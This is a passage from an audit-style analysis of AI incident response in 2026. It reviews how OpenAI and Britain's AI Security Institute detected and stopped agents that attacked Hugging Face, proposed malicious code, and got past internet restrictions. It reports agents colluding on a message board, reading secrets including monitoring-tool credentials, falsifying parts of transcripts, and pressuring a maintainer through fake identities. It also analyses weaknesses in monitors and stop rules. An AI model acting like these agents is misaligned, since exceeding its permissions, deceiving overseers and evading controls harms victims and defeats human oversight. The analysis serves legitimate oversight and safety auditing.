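There was plenty to detect during the breach. METR sent Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to OpenAI for six days to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or roughly 13,000 a day. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's timeline contains no alert from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July until 19 July, eleven and a half days later.

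Hugging Face, the victim, supplied the evidence that finally settled what had happened. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its records also contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. These records were a full link to the facts, because neither the agents nor OpenAI's monitors had written them, but they did not become available until a week after the breach had ended.

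The alert on 19 July led responders to stop runs, but they only began doing so five hours and 34 minutes later. An agent that acts every ten seconds can complete about 2,000 actions in that time. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Nothing in the timeline suggests that they used these credentials to silence the tool, but an auditor would want to know whether they could have.

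Staff took even longer to find everything they needed to stop. On 23 July they reported that they had shut down all workloads involving the model's family. On 29 July they found another version of the model still in use, with little traffic. An auditor would have checked whether any model of that family could still get computing power.

### What OpenAI changed and what it was still building

OpenAI's main remedy is the 30-minute rule, which expects paged staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that a severe alert is a false positive. This is an improvement on June, when staff apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

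OpenAI hasn't publicly settled the details that determine whether the rule would have changed the outcome in June. It describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, but the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from other tools, so an alert like the one in June may not start the 30 minutes. "False positive" is also ambiguous. Staff could call a port sweep a false positive because it came from a hacking test, even though the sweep was real. The rule should specify that an alert is a false positive only if the activity didn't happen or the agent had permission for it.

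If the rule had applied on 19 July and staff had been paged at once, the time limit for deciding would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and the time limit starts only when they are paged. An hour could therefore pass before it expires, enough for 360 actions at one every ten seconds.

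The rule also depends on people carrying it out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, says it calls for an immediate pause, while OpenAI's own report refers to an "option" to end experiments and an expectation to pause them. OpenAI hasn't said what happens if staff do neither. In August it was still working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations when paged staff don't respond "within a short period of time". Until that worked, an evaluation would continue by default if nobody responded.

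OpenAI's report lists finished and unfinished measures together under the heading "Changes made", so an auditor has to read the verbs. The status of the main ones, with later developments, is:

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | What has emerged since |
|---|---|---|
| Pages at any hour for the most severe alerts | In force | Outside frontier training, alerts to people reportedly work only in office hours |
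| Pause within 30 minutes unless the alert is false | In force as an expectation | In September, staff stopped a run about two and a half hours after acknowledging an alert |
| Automatic termination when nobody answers | Being built | An automatic stop failed in September; since November, monitors can order stops through Control Room |
| Tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task | Being developed | Control Room can halt jobs, by OpenAI's account within 35 seconds |
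| Rules on who may stop and restart work | Being written | In September, staff were unsure whether a run should have stopped |
| Decoys and automated probes | Being added | No public results known |

Control Room seems to provide many of the missing mechanisms, but it still has to receive a stop order. An auditor would need to send a test alert when nobody is there to answer it, to find out whether an unanswered alert now leads to a stop order.

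The automated probes regularly test whether controls work as intended. They amount to frequent proof tests if each one continues until a stop occurs. Probes that end when an alert appears would have given OpenAI's system a pass on 27 June.

### The claim of more than a day's warning

OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim about detection is plausible. The agents discussed the message board and the attack openly in their reasoning, so a judge that read it would have had a good chance of noticing.

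The evidence is still weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already understood. For its retrospective reviews, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at finding the types of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI doesn't make clear how much of that tuning is in the deployed version.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues say the ExploitGym experiments of July launched tens of thousands of agents, all instructed to hack something. If a monitor had wrongly raised severe alerts for 1% of 20,000 such agents, staff would have received 200 false pages. The real page might have arrived more than a day early, but staff might still have had to check false ones before reaching it.

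The records the monitor reads may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified parts, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, but someone should check whether they do. The investigation did not aim to confirm OpenAI's claims, and OpenAI's planned remediation was also outside its scope.

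How useful a page "more than a day" before the breach would have been depends on when OpenAI considers the breach to have begun. If it counts from 04:38 on 11 July, when agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face machine, the page would have come before an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials with the others at 09:41 on 10 July. If it counts from 16:07 on 11 July, when agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, the page could have come after the agents had the credentials.

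The biggest gap in the claim is that a page alerts staff but doesn't itself stop anything. OpenAI already had more than a day's warning. The sighting in May came about six weeks before the breach, the June alert two weeks before, and the July alert six days before. None of them led to a stop that prevented the breach. A fourth warning would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently, and replaying old transcripts can't test that.

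A better test would freeze the monitor and run it on hacking evaluations it was not tuned on, including many in which the agents stayed within their assignments. OpenAI could publish when the first severe alert appeared and how many false severe alerts the monitor raised. The auditor could then plant the same alerts with on-call staff at different hours and record how many evaluations stopped.

OpenAI makes a similar retrospective claim about auto-review, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This claim is more relevant to enforcement because auto-review can block an action or ask a person to confirm it. But OpenAI had not applied auto-review to these evaluations, and it hasn't published how many transcripts it tested.

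### The stop at Britain's AI Security Institute

A week after OpenAI began containing its incident, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident too. It was running a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. On the morning of 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project.

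Within an hour of the alert, AISI had terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines. It stopped all related evaluations, not just the run that had raised the alert, and disabled internal access to its most capable models. People therefore had the authority to stop the work and used it, and they stopped much more than OpenAI did on 5 July.

The later review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, the earliest on 25 July. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI admits that the alert came from general security monitoring after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. If the activity went on for three days before the alert, responding instantly instead of in an hour would have shortened it by less than 2%.

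Meanwhile, outsiders limited the damage. A human maintainer of the open-source project refused the malicious code, despite pressure from fake identities that the agent had created. AISI has since promised monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and on 1 October it published an update on the changes made and the work remaining. OpenAI (2026) said in early August that it would review how it agrees on monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers.

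### OpenAI's September stop and the pause that followed

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring raised an alert, and a person acknowledged it. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the person acknowledged the alert.

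The safety case, as quoted, relied on detection, which worked, and didn't mention stopping. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says a "kill switch" failed. Planting a violation in a harmless training run and sending it through the whole chain would probably have revealed the fault earlier.

It is also unclear whether staff broke the 30-minute rule. Two and a half hours is five times the limit, but OpenAI may have given the alert a lower severity. The delay before anyone acknowledged the alert isn't public either, so the total time from the first message to the stop could be longer than two and a half hours.

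OpenAI handled the scope much better than in July. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done further security testing. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. After the July outage, evaluations had restarted within two days. This time OpenAI set conditions for restarting, although it would judge for itself whether it had met them.

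### How much the successful stops establish

The July and September responses show that people at both organisations can stop evaluations or training runs after a real alert, and sometimes choose a wide stop even when it is expensive. But they don't establish a reliable rate. If we count AISI's response as one success in one trial of responding within an hour, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 5%. If we drop the time limit and count OpenAI's September stop as a second success, this lower bound rises to 22%.

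Even these figures are generous, because the sample includes only violations that somebody noticed and disclosed. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI delayed disclosing another incident, which it called an instance of misalignment similar to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Other alerts may have occurred that nobody outside the company knows about, including some that staff handled well.

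OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many severe alerts its monitors have raised since August, how many were correct, and how many led to a pause within 30 minutes, with nights and weekends listed separately. It could also publish how often an unanswered alert stopped the work automatically, how many automated probes ended in an actual stop, and who approved each restart. The most informative number would be how many times staff received a correct alert and let the run continue, as they did on 27 June.
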